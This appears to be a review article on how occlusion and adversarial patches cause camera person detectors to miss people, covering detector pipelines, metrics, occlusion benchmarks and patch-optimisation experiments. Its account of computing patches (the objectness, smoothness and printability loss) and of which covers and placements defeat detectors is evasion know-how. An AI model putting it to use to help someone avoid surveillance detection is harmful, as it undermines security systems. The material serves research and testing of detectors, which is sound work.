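# How occlusion defeats camera detection of people and movement

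## How cameras detect people and movement, and what a cover changes

Occlusion occurs when something nearer the camera blocks its view of part or all of a target. Security cameras, driver-assistance systems and some robots run software that looks for people in images, and those people are often occluded because they stand behind parked cars, carry boxes, fold their arms and walk past one another. In CityPersons, a collection of street images that researchers use to test pedestrian detectors, 70% of the pedestrians are occluded, according to the survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020). The occlusion level is the percentage of a person's surface that would otherwise be visible to the camera but is covered.

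A cover can make detection software miss a person whom any human viewer would notice at once. It can do this in two ways, which are often confused. It hides part of the image that the software needs, and its visible surface can also cause the software to miss the person, especially when someone has computed a pattern for that purpose. Telling the two effects apart requires some knowledge of how the software processes an image.

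### From image to alarm

A person detector is a model that draws boxes around people in an image and gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on many images with the correct boxes marked. The software first resizes the camera's frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels. The network's early layers compute features, which are numbers that represent edges and textures in each small region. Later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as a head above a pair of shoulders, and the last layers turn the features into candidate boxes.

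Detectors do this last step in different ways, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main families. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify and refine them. One-stage detectors, including the widely installed YOLO family, predict boxes and scores across the whole image in a single pass. A third family uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, to produce a fixed number of boxes directly.

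YOLO26 has two kinds of output. The dense output holds 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and one score for every class of object. A single person produces many of these candidates, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The default output skips this step because that part of the network is trained to give one box per object, and it returns at most 300 boxes. When one person stands partly behind another, their boxes overlap, and non-maximum suppression may delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's, causing a miss.

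The software then discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold, which somebody has to choose. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared eleven current models, using a threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of object classes and 0.3 for detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) used 0.7. If a man half hidden behind a car scores 0.45, the software reports him at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 0.7. A cover therefore only has to push the score below the threshold, not close to zero. Lowering the threshold restores the detection, but it also produces more false ones, such as boxes around coats and lampposts.

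Detections that pass the threshold go to a rule that decides whether to sound an alarm, for instance when a person's box stays inside a marked zone for ten frames in a row. Many systems first run a tracker, which links one person's boxes across frames into a path. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that losing someone in one frame may matter little if the system recovers the identity over time, but that missed detections can also suppress an alarm altogether. Whether a missed detection suppresses the alarm depends as much on the rule as on the detector.

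Some newer systems replace the detector with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input and can return the coordinates of a box when asked to locate a person. The box usually comes without a score, so there is no threshold to set. Several of the models Liang and colleagues tested write the coordinates as ordinary text whether or not the target is visible, so a box from such a model is poor evidence that anybody is there.

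A motion detector compares each video frame with earlier ones, or with a stored model of the empty scene, and reports where the pixels have changed. It does not recognise what changed, so a swaying branch can set it off. It may miss a person who keeps still or who moves behind a stationary cover.

### Counting hits and misses

Testers judge a detector's box by comparing it with the true box, which a human annotator has usually drawn. They measure intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector boxes only the upper half of the person. The overlap is 10,000 square pixels and the combined area is 20,000, so the IoU is 0.5, which is the usual minimum for a pass. If a wall hides slightly more than half of the person and the detector tightly boxes the visible part, the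 detection fails the test when the true box surrounds the whole body, even though the detector has found the person. The same detection would pass if the true box surrounded only the visible part. The CityPersons dataset has both kinds of true box, as Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*.

A false negative is a person who gets no correct box, such as a woman behind a hedge whom the detector misses. A false positive is a box that matches nobody, such as one around a coat on a hook. Recall is the share of people present whom the system detects. If ten people cross a yard and eight get correct boxes, recall is 0.8. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct. If the detector drew nine boxes in total, precision is 8/9, or about 0.89.

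Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate it by measuring the precision and recall of the boxes above each threshold, then taking the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the test images contain two people and the detector returns three boxes, a correct one with a score of 0.9, a false one with 0.6 and a correct one with 0.4. A threshold just under 0.9 keeps only the first box, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to just under 0.6 adds the false box, which reduces precision to 0.5 and leaves recall unchanged. Lowering it to just under 0.4 adds the second correct box, which raises precision to 0.67 and recall to 1. With the best precision available at each level of recall, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83.

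AP depends on the order of the scores, but an installed system compares each score with a threshold. If a cover lowers the first score in this example from 0.9 to 0.65, the order and the AP stay the same, but a system with its threshold at 0.7 now reports nobody. Published AP figures also vary with the cut-off that testers apply to the scores before they draw the curve. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) reports that the older detector YOLOv3, tested on ordinary images, had a mean AP over all object classes of 55.4% with a cut-off of 0.001 and 40.9% with one of 0.5.

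Experiments on deliberate evasion mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test frames or trials in which the detector misses the person. If someone carries a printed board through 200 frames and the detector misses them in 65, the ASR is 32.5%. Studies define a miss differently. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts a miss when no person box has an IoU above 0.5. The thermal-image study also required a detection to have a score of 0.7, so a well-placed box with a score of 0.6 counted as a miss.

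An ASR also needs a baseline, because a blank board of the same size would also prevent some detections. Liang and colleagues therefore count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey square. If a grey board defeats the detector in 20 of the 200 frames, 180 remain, and if the printed board defeats it in 45 of those, the conditional rate is 25%. They also divide the failures into three kinds: no box at all, a box around the pattern instead of the person, and a box that fits neither.

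### Where the cover is

Much of what hides people is part of the scene, such as parked cars, walls, counters and hedges. These objects hide some parts of the body more than others. Gilroy and colleagues cite an analysis of the Caltech Pedestrian images, taken from a moving car, in which the lower part of the person tended to be hidden and the upper part visible. Fences and foliage leave the person visible in scattered pieces. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues call this diffuse occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), and found that it can reduce the accuracy of recognition models far more than that of human viewers.

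People hold or wear other covers, such as a box, an umbrella, a poster, a bag or a long coat. Ordinary clothes also cover the body, but they have little effect on detection because detectors learn what people look like from pictures of dressed people. In computer-generated tests, the thermal-image study's detector missed 4.65% of figures in ordinary clothing.

A person's own hands and limbs can hide the rest of the body, as when someone folds their arms or crouches. This is usually called self-occlusion, and Gilroy and colleagues complain that test collections have mostly ignored it when grading how much of a pedestrian is hidden. Being hidden behind another person causes a different problem, because the person in front also has the features the detector responds to. A cover can also be on or near the lens, where a hand, a sticker or a raindrop affects everything behind it. Truncation, where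 the edge of the picture cuts a person off, similarly reduces how much of them is visible, but nothing covers them.

Small covers rarely hide much of a body. Gilroy and colleagues adapted a rule that burn doctors use, assigning 9% of the body's visible surface to the head, 36% to the torso, 9% to each arm and 18% to each leg. A car hiding both legs and a large box hiding the torso each give an occlusion level of 36%.

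### Why a hand can hide a whole person

Light rays from the top and bottom of an object cross at the lens, forming similar triangles in front of it and behind it. An object of height *H* at distance *d* therefore has a height of *f* × *H*/*d* in the image, where *f* is a constant of the camera. The relative heights of two objects in the same picture depend only on their values of *H*/*d*.

A hand held near the lens can hide a whole person, because an object's size in the picture depends on its real size divided by its distance from the lens. For a hand 18 cm long held 30 cm away, that ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. For a person 1.75 m tall standing 3 m away, it is 1.75/3 = 0.58, so the hand hides them from head to foot if it is in the right place. The hand is also wide enough, since the ratio is 0.30 for a palm 9 cm across and 0.15 for shoulders 45 cm across.

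If the person in the picture holds the same hand out towards the camera, 2.4 m from the lens, the ratio falls to 0.18/2.4 = 0.075. In the image, the hand is then about 13% of the person's height, and its area is about 3% of a rectangle drawn around the body.

By the same proportion, a cover at distance *z* from the lens has to be *H* × *z*/*D* tall to completely hide a person of height *H* at distance *D*.

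| Distance of the cover from the lens | Height needed to hide a 1.75 m person 3 m away |
|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 6 cm |
| 0.30 m | 18 cm |
| 1.00 m | 58 cm |
| 2.40 m | 1.40 m |
| 2.90 m | 1.69 m |

A cover can therefore be small only if it is near the lens. The difference in size grows as the person moves farther from the camera. If the person stands 10 m away, a 5 cm cover is enough at 30 cm from the lens, while a board at arm's length from the body has to be about 1.65 m tall. An installer's main concern is therefore whether people can reach the lens. A passer-by can put a hand in front of a doorbell camera or a laptop, but usually not in front of a camera high on a wall. The calculation treats the lens as a single point, so it fails for very small things on the glass. A speck narrower than the lens opening blurs and dims the picture without hiding anything completely.

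Liang and colleagues placed square patterns on people in digital images. Each square was half as wide as the person, covered roughly a tenth of the area of the box around someone standing upright, and left the head and limbs in view. Five of the six detectors missed more than half of the people they had found when a grey square of the same size was used. Geometry cannot account for this loss, because by the reckoning above, a cover as small as a sheet of paper on the chest should hardly matter.

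### Two routes to a miss

The first way occlusion defeats detection is by removing evidence. If a person's legs are hidden, they add nothing to the features the detector uses, so its score for that person drops. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector no longer reports the person. Kassaw and colleagues note that even an ideal model might lose accuracy when part of the information is missing, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show a defect. They call a model robust if its accuracy falls not much faster than an ideal model's would, and they use human viewers to approximate that ideal.

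The second route is through the cover's surface, which produces its own features, and these may count as evidence against a person or for something else. An early experiment in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference, although it involved naming vehicles, not finding people. The test images showed vehicles behind two to four pasted-in objects, such as animals and furniture, which in most cases hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle. Three standard networks named 90 to 95% of the uncovered vehicles correctly, but only 50 to 63% of the covered ones. Human participants named 93.3% of the covered vehicles correctly, so the visible parts generally held enough information. The human figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out more than 5,000 of 25,000 typed answers, which fitted either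 none of the five vehicle types or more than one. It would still be about 73% if all of those answers counted as wrong.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the covers' texture. Units in the network that respond to fur may fire at a cat in front of a car and distort the network's response to the car, whereas a blank mask activates fewer such units. In line with this, adding a memory component to one network improved its accuracy when blank masks covered the target, but not when real objects did. The networks in that test are now old, and the gap has narrowed. Kassaw and colleagues tested a larger set of images with natural occlusion and found that transformer models were only modestly less accurate than people.

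A plain cover is one whose surface nobody designed to mislead a detector, such as a hand, a box or a blank board. It works mainly by the first route, though its texture can contribute something by the second. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to lower a detector's score for the person carrying it, and its strength lies in the second route. The thermal-image study isolated the effect of the surface by keeping the simulated garment's shape the same and changing only its pattern. The detector missed 4.65% of the figures in ordinary clothing, 38.19% with a random pattern and 86.38% with a computed one. The result for the random pattern shows that a surface can cause many missed detections even when nobody has optimised it.

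Lee and Kolter suppressed detections with almost no covering. Their pattern filled at most 8% of the image and appeared at random positions, so it overlapped an object only by chance. The mean AP of YOLOv3 still fell from 55.4% to 13.8%. A detector computes its features at each point from a wide surrounding area, and it placed most of its candidate boxes on the pattern. A paper print in front of a webcam also suppressed detections of objects beside it, though it had less effect on objects farther away.

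### What the person knows, carries and controls

Most occlusion is accidental. When it is deliberate, a test needs a threat model, which is a description of what the person wants, knows and can do. In nearly all this research, the person wants to avoid detection while in view of the camera. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this as an evasion attack on machine learning, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not its training or code.

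Attackers differ in how much they know about the detection system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to submit images and read the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Covering the lens with a hand requires no knowledge of the system, but computing a pattern requires a model to compute it on. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full access to one detector and expects the pattern to work on others too, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) states. Experiments therefore test a pattern either on the model used to compute it (a white-box test) or on a different model (a transfer test). For someone judging an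 installed system whose model is not public, the transfer result is usually more relevant, and the white-box result describes a bad case for the system.

Bagley and colleagues assume the person carries flat objects that attract no attention, such as papers, tablets, phones and posters. Other researchers print patterns on clothes so that the patterns show from more angles. The person also chooses where to stand, which way to face and when to move. Unlike a digital attacker, they cannot edit the pixels once the camera has recorded them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists several obstacles: printing loses fine detail, light changes, bodies bend and turn, and a site may have several cameras with different lenses and angles. The person normally cannot change the confidence threshold or the alarm rule.

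Real attackers may use simple methods instead of computed patterns. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the software had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions that used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Detecting fraudulent web pages is very different from detecting people on camera, but the finding is a reason to include the raised hand and the cardboard box in any test of a person detector.

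## Benchmarks that grade detection by how much of a person is covered

To measure how much occlusion harms detection, researchers sort the people in test images by occlusion level and count the misses at each level. Most of these images are street scenes filmed from a moving car. Datasets define these levels differently, so a miss rate for "heavy" occlusion means little without the dataset's definition.

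### Four datasets and their scales

The Caltech Pedestrian dataset comes from about ten hours of video shot from a car in and around Los Angeles. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, who made the dataset and describe it in *Pedestrian Detection*, had annotators draw one box around the visible part of each partly hidden pedestrian and another around the whole body, guessing where the hidden parts were. The share covered is one minus the ratio of the visible box's area to the full box's area. They call 1 to 35% partial occlusion and 35 to 80% heavy occlusion, and they usually treat anyone more than 80% covered as fully occluded.

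Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, made the full box more uniform. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned it into a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest one around the person's visible pixels. The paper defines its "occlusion ratio" as the visible area divided by the full area, so the share of the person that is covered is one minus that ratio. The standard "reasonable" subset includes people up to 35% covered. Zhang and colleagues gave no limits for a heavy subset, and later papers differ slightly. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) and *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) both use 35 to 80%, while Gilroy and colleagues list 35 to 75%.

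Annotators for EuroCity Persons, a dataset from 31 European cities, estimated each person's occlusion by eye and chose one of three bands, as Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) describe in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*. KITTI, an older driving dataset, has verbal occlusion levels instead of percentages. The benchmark's official page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, uses these levels to define its easy, moderate and hard tests.

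| Dataset | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | partial, 1–35% | heavy, 35–80% | full, over 80% |
| CityPersons | reasonable, up to 35% | heavy, usually 35–80% | none |
| EuroCity Persons | low, 10–40% | moderate, 40–80% | strong, over 80% |
| KITTI | fully visible | partly occluded | difficult to see |

A pedestrian who is 38% covered is heavily occluded on Caltech's scale but lightly occluded on EuroCity's. One who is 85% covered is excluded from the usual scores on both, because Caltech's heavy subset and EuroCity's "occluded" test subset both stop at 80%. KITTI's tests vary people's size as well as how much of them is covered. The easy test requires a box at least 40 pixels tall, but the moderate and hard tests accept 25 pixels, and the hard test also includes people half cut off by the edge of the picture. Scores therefore fall from easy to hard partly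 because the people are smaller and truncated.

The datasets also differ in ways that adjusting the bands would not remove. Zhang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on Caltech and found a miss rate of 10.3% on the reasonable subset and 68.3% on the heavy one. Braun and colleagues' best all-round version of the same detector had miss rates of 8.1% on EuroCity's reasonable subset and 33.9% on its occluded one. These are log-average miss rates, which average the miss rates at nine settings that allow between one false box per hundred images and one per image. Caltech's images are 640 by 480 pixels, while EuroCity's are 1,920 by 1,024. Training data matters too. When Braun and colleagues left out people who were more than 40% covered, the miss rate on the occluded subset was 50.8%. The heavily covered groups can also be small. *Imagine the Unseen* counts 273 people in Caltech's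 heavy test subset, so one percentage point there represents fewer than three people.

### Grading by body surface

Boxes are a crude measure of a body because much of the area inside them is background. The method of Gilroy and colleagues instead estimates how much of the body's surface is covered. A network first locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, knees and ankles, and gives each a visibility score, with low-scoring points counted as hidden. A second network then outlines the person's visible pixels, and any remaining point outside that outline also counts as hidden. Each body part has a fixed share of the surface, taken from the rule of nines that burn doctors use. Most parts count as visible only if the points at both ends are visible, so a thigh needs both its hip and its knee.

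A woman stands behind a car whose bonnet hides her from the upper thighs down. Her hips pass the visibility check, but her knees and ankles fail. Both thighs and both lower legs therefore count as hidden, at 9% each, so her occlusion level is 36%. The two-box method gives about 50% if the visible box is as wide as the full one, because the hips are roughly halfway up the body and the visible box has about half the area. On EuroCity's scale, 36% is low occlusion and 50% is moderate.

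The percentage given by the surface method changes in jumps. If the bonnet is a few centimetres higher and hides her hips too, the whole lower torso counts as hidden, which adds 18% and makes her 54% occluded.

To check the method, Gilroy and colleagues pasted covers onto pictures of people and counted how many of each person's pixels remained visible. Across 200 images, their grades followed the pixel count more closely than CityPersons' boxes did. The pixel counts came from Mask R-CNN, a network that also forms part of the method, so the check was not fully independent. Computer-generated scenes allow an exact measurement, although neither the people nor the covers are real. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) rendered each of 573 street scenes with and without the covering objects, then divided each pedestrian's pixel count with the objects by the count without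 them.

### Seven detectors from 0 to 99%

In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) used the surface method to build a test set of 820 people in 724 images. They divided the people into ten levels, from 0–9% to 90–99% covered, with at least 55 people in each. Some of the objects covering people were in the original photographs, and the team pasted in others digitally to fill the whole range. They checked complex cases at very high levels of occlusion by hand.

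They tested seven detectors with publicly available weights, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Three were two-stage models (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN) and three were one-stage models (RetinaNet, SSD and its lighter variant SSDlite). The seventh, CenterNet, finds the centre of an object and then predicts its size. Scores were mean AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector lost marks for badly fitting boxes as well as for misses.

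| Detector | Mean AP, all levels |
|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 |
| SSDlite | 0.464 |
| SSD | 0.412 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 |
| R-FCN | 0.411 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 |
| RetinaNet | 0.361 |

AP fell as occlusion rose, but the number of people detected generally dropped markedly only after more than about half of the body was covered. RetinaNet, though, began to miss people at about 30%. CenterNet had the highest AP up to 80% coverage, and Mask R-CNN had the highest beyond that. With as few as 55 people at a level, one person can shift the detection rate by nearly two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring levels mean little.

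SSD and SSDlite found the most people at high occlusion levels, but they also produced about 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as Mask R-CNN. In one image, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one scored 0.88. SSD returned 84, and the correct one scored about 0.2. Even a permissive confidence threshold of 0.3 would discard that detection. If this image is typical, SSD and SSDlite would lose much of their apparent advantage with heavily covered people in an installed system.

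The ranking also depends on the test. When Gilroy and colleagues ran the same seven models on KITTI, Mask R-CNN came first.

### Newer detectors

Those seven designs date from 2015 to 2019. More recent tests show the same decline, though they all use coarser levels of occlusion. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector from 2023, on KITTI and tested it on 709 other pedestrians from the same dataset. It missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded. The occluded pedestrians were farther away on average, at 16.9 m compared with 13.2 m for the fully visible ones, so occlusion may not account for the whole difference.

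These figures come from a detector tested on streets like those it was trained on. The same team labelled 350 frames from Lagos, where the AP of a KITTI-trained detector fell from 88% to 45%. A detector trained on CityPersons reached 74% on those frames. A change of city can evidently lower AP as much as occlusion does, which is a reason to test a system on footage from its own site.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity Persons dataset, whose annotations mark 17 points on each body as visible or hidden. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose model released in 2025, missed 20% of all pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25, 31% at 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, an older two-stage design trained specifically on pedestrians, missed only 6%, 8% and 11% at the same thresholds.

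Small models that run on cheap hardware have the most room for improvement. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a lightweight crowd detector with a recall of 52.9% on CityPersons, against 50.8% for a competing model that uses more than twice the computation. Both figures are for the whole dataset, so they do not show how many of the people the detectors missed were covered and how many were just small.

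Detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names may not lower their confidence scores when the target is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three such models, Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3, on cans and other objects in cluttered scenes for robots. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the models' confident detections landed on the target. Grounding DINO's confidence had no correlation with how much of the target was visible, while the correlations for OWLv2 and SAM 3 were 0.45 and 0.25. Picking out one can among several is harder than finding any person, so the failure rates may not carry over to people. The result is still a reason not to treat a steady score as proof of a clear view.

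There is little evidence on how well vision-language models detect partly hidden people. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) introduced O-Bench, a benchmark for the broader question of how well these models perceive occlusion.

### Heads and legs

Two people with the same occlusion level may have very different parts showing. Gilroy and colleagues divided their images by whether the head was visible and ran Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on each group. Detection declined with occlusion in much the same way in both groups, and they concluded that the models did not depend on seeing a head. Their text lists 582 people with visible heads and 252 with hidden heads, which adds up to 834 instead of the stated total of 820. Their figure shows 568 people with visible heads, which matches the total.

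Braun and colleagues, by contrast, looked through Faster R-CNN's misses and judged people with hidden heads to be particularly difficult to detect. They suggested that such cases are rare in the training data. They examined individual failures without counting them, so their evidence is weaker than a comparison of two groups, but Gilroy's hidden-head group was small once divided among ten levels.

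In the much larger test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the miss rate rose most when leg joints were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

Two features of the data probably exaggerate this contrast. An eye counts as hidden when someone simply faces away from the camera, and the detectors found people seen from behind slightly more often than people seen from the front, so the small effect for eyes and noses does not show that covering a whole head is harmless. A parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee too, and often the hip, so the figure for ankles includes the effect of losing much of the lower body.

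The boxes may also add to the effect. EuroCity's true boxes surround the whole body, including hidden legs, while COCO's surround only what is visible. A model trained on COCO may therefore fail the IoU test on a pedestrian it has found. In line with this, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate of the COCO-trained YOLOv12-S by 33 points, but by only 21 after further training on CityPersons, which has full-body boxes. Onyenweaku and colleagues' detector, which also learned from full-body boxes, typically drew boxes of the correct full height even around largely occluded people. Some published misses are therefore people an alarm system would have reported.

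### Human viewers

Direct comparisons between detectors and people on images of pedestrians graded by how much is covered are lacking. According to KITTI's official page, human viewers failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hard test. That figure is not comparable with a detector's 27% miss rate on largely occluded pedestrians, because the hard test also contains all the easier boxes. If a tenth of the boxes were heavily covered targets and every human failure fell among them, people would have missed a fifth of that group.

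Braun and colleagues cite an estimate from before 2018 that pedestrian detectors made about ten times as many errors as an attentive human. The estimate is for pedestrian detection in general. Dollár and colleagues found that people did well at detecting pedestrians more than 30 pixels tall and noticeably worse with smaller ones, so a fair comparison would also have to hold size constant. The closest recent evidence is still from Kassaw and colleagues, who found that transformer models were only modestly less accurate than people at recognising partly covered objects, an easier task than finding a person in a street.

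### Hands and held objects

There is little evidence on occlusion by hands and held objects. The occlusion bands in these datasets record how much of a person is covered, not what covers them, and the people filmed were not trying to hide. Dollár and colleagues sorted Caltech's occlusions into 126 possible patterns and found that seven accounted for nearly 97% of them, almost all with the cover at the bottom or the side. A board held against the chest leaves the head and legs visible, a pattern that hardly occurs in the data.

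The usual ways of grading would also miss it. The two-box method gives an occlusion level of zero when the head and feet are visible, because the tightest box around them is the box around the whole body. The surface method also gives zero for a board that covers the chest and stomach but leaves the shoulders and hips showing, because the board hides none of the 17 points. A slightly larger board that hides both shoulders and both hips raises the level to 63%, because the upper arms and thighs then count as hidden along with the torso. A hand over the mouth doesn't change the level, because the head counts as visible if a single eye or ear is showing.

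Khoshkdahan and colleagues come closest to testing how carried objects affect detection. They compared pedestrians whose elbows were sharply bent, as when holding a phone or carrying something, with those whose arms were straighter. The detectors missed pedestrians with sharply bent elbows less often, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Ordinary carrying does not seem to make people hard to detect, and the bent arm may make their outline more distinctive. But the study recorded elbow angle, not the object, and most phones and shopping bags cover very little of the body.

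*PMMA* (2026) tested seven detectors on people with canes and other mobility aids. DINO, a transformer detector, had the best score on unobstructed people but did poorly on partly and fully occluded ones, so someone choosing a detector by its score on unobstructed people could easily pick the wrong one. Cane users were the hardest group, probably because canes are thin and the detectors mistook cane users for pedestrians without canes. This labeling error would not affect a system that only needs to know whether a person is present.

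CityPersons also does not score people who are sitting or in unusual positions, and Braun and colleagues left out people who were sitting, lying or behind glass. These benchmarks therefore don't measure how well a detector finds someone crouching behind a shop counter with a box in front of them, though a security camera may have to detect such a person.

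## Image experiments that compare plain covers with computed patterns

A parked car hides part of a pedestrian and also adds its own features to the image, and these two effects are hard to separate in a benchmark built from street scenes. Researchers can separate them in image experiments by pasting a cover onto a photograph of a person, then changing the cover's surface while keeping its size and position the same.

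### How researchers compute a patch

Most of these experiments are based on a method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019). Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. Thys and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would hide many different people from YOLOv2, an early one-stage detector.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until the network draws the right boxes. Thys and colleagues froze the weights and adjusted the patch's pixels instead. They started with random noise and pasted it onto photographs of people, with small random changes in size, angle, brightness and contrast to imitate real filming. The detector processed the photographs, and the software calculated a loss, a number that falls as the patch gets better at hiding people. The software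 then calculated how each pixel affected the loss, changed all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeated the process many times.

The loss has three parts:

*L* = *O* + *a* × *S* + *b* × *P*

YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a separate score for each class. *O* is the highest objectness score in the image. The detector misses a person only when every box around them falls below the threshold, so the software tries to lower the highest score.

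*S* measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next. A pixel with a value of 0.8, compared with two neighbours with values of 0.5 and 0.4, adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to *S*. This term favours smooth areas over fine speckle, which a camera would blur. *P* adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. The weights *a* and *b* set how much *S* and *P* count.

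The smoothness term *S* and the printability term *P* are meant to help the patch work when printed, so a patch computed without them should do at least as well in a purely digital test. Bagley and colleagues found that the smoothness term made almost no difference to their own patches in digital images. Unexpectedly, a patch that they computed by the same method as the original Thys patch, but without the printability term, lowered YOLOv2's AP only to 44.60, while the original lowered it to 24.97. The printability term is unlikely to help a patch that is never printed, so the gap may reflect variation between computed patches.

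Computed patches can vary widely in how well they hide people. Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, computed patches from 20 starting pictures of different objects. Depending on the patch, between 42.90% and 82.76% of people were hidden from the YOLOv2 detector. A result for one patch is therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest patch that someone could compute would work.

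### The cover's share of the damage

Thys and colleagues tested their patches on the INRIA dataset, which consists mostly of photographs showing pedestrians at full length. As a control, they pasted a patch of random noise onto the same people in the same way. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, recall was 100% with no patch, 87.14% with noise and 26.46% with the best computed patch. Noise lowered recall by 12.86 percentage points, about 17% of the 73.54-point drop with the computed patch.

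Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes on the uncovered photographs as the true boxes, so its score without a patch was 100% even if it missed people. Anyone it missed was left out of the count, and any false detection, such as a box around a lamppost, counted as a person. If a detector finds 80 of 100 people and a patch leaves it with 26.46% of those detections, its real recall is about 21%. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) uses the same convention, so it reports an AP of 1.000 for uncovered people.

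The 17% also depends on how strong the computed pattern is. Thys and colleagues made another patch to lower the detector's score for the class "person" instead of its objectness score. Recall with that patch was 77.58%, a loss of 22.42 points. The same noise control would account for 57% of that loss, because this pattern was much weaker while the effect of the noise was unchanged.

YOLOv2 tended to label the most effective patches "teddy bear", so Xue and colleagues tested whether finding a toy was enough to make it miss the person. They pasted an ordinary picture of a teddy bear, and then a patch computed from that picture, onto the 602 people that YOLOv2 could find in the INRIA test images. The picture hid 9.38% of the people and the patch hid 84.81%, so a recognisable object on someone's chest evidently does little by itself. They also computed a patch from a different picture, using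 a loss that discouraged YOLOv2 from labelling the patch as anything, and it still hid 71.92%.

When Xue and colleagues retested the patch that Thys and colleagues had released, it hid only 47.31% of people, although the original experiment implies 73.54% on the same detector and dataset. Differences in the size of the pasted patch or in the threshold could explain the gap. A control is useful only if testers run it under the same conditions as the patch.

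### The same patch on other detectors

Controls matter even more when testers try a patch on a detector other than the one it was computed for. Bagley and colleagues pasted a random patch and the Thys patch onto people in the INRIA test images and ran eight detectors on them. Five were versions of YOLOv5, a later one-stage detector with sizes from n (smallest) to x (largest). Another, DETR, is a transformer detector. The last column below gives the drop in AP from the random patch divided by the drop from the Thys patch. Without a patch, every detector's AP is 100, again because its own boxes served as the true ones.

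| Detector | AP with random patch | AP with Thys patch | Random patch's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (the target) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 10% |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 12% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 9% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 13% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 55% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 20% |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 46% |

On YOLOv5x, the Thys patch lowered AP by 19.35 points. The random patch, which served as a control, lowered it by 11.60, so the computed pattern added 7.75 points. On DETR, the Thys patch roughly halved AP, and the random patch alone produced nearly half that drop.

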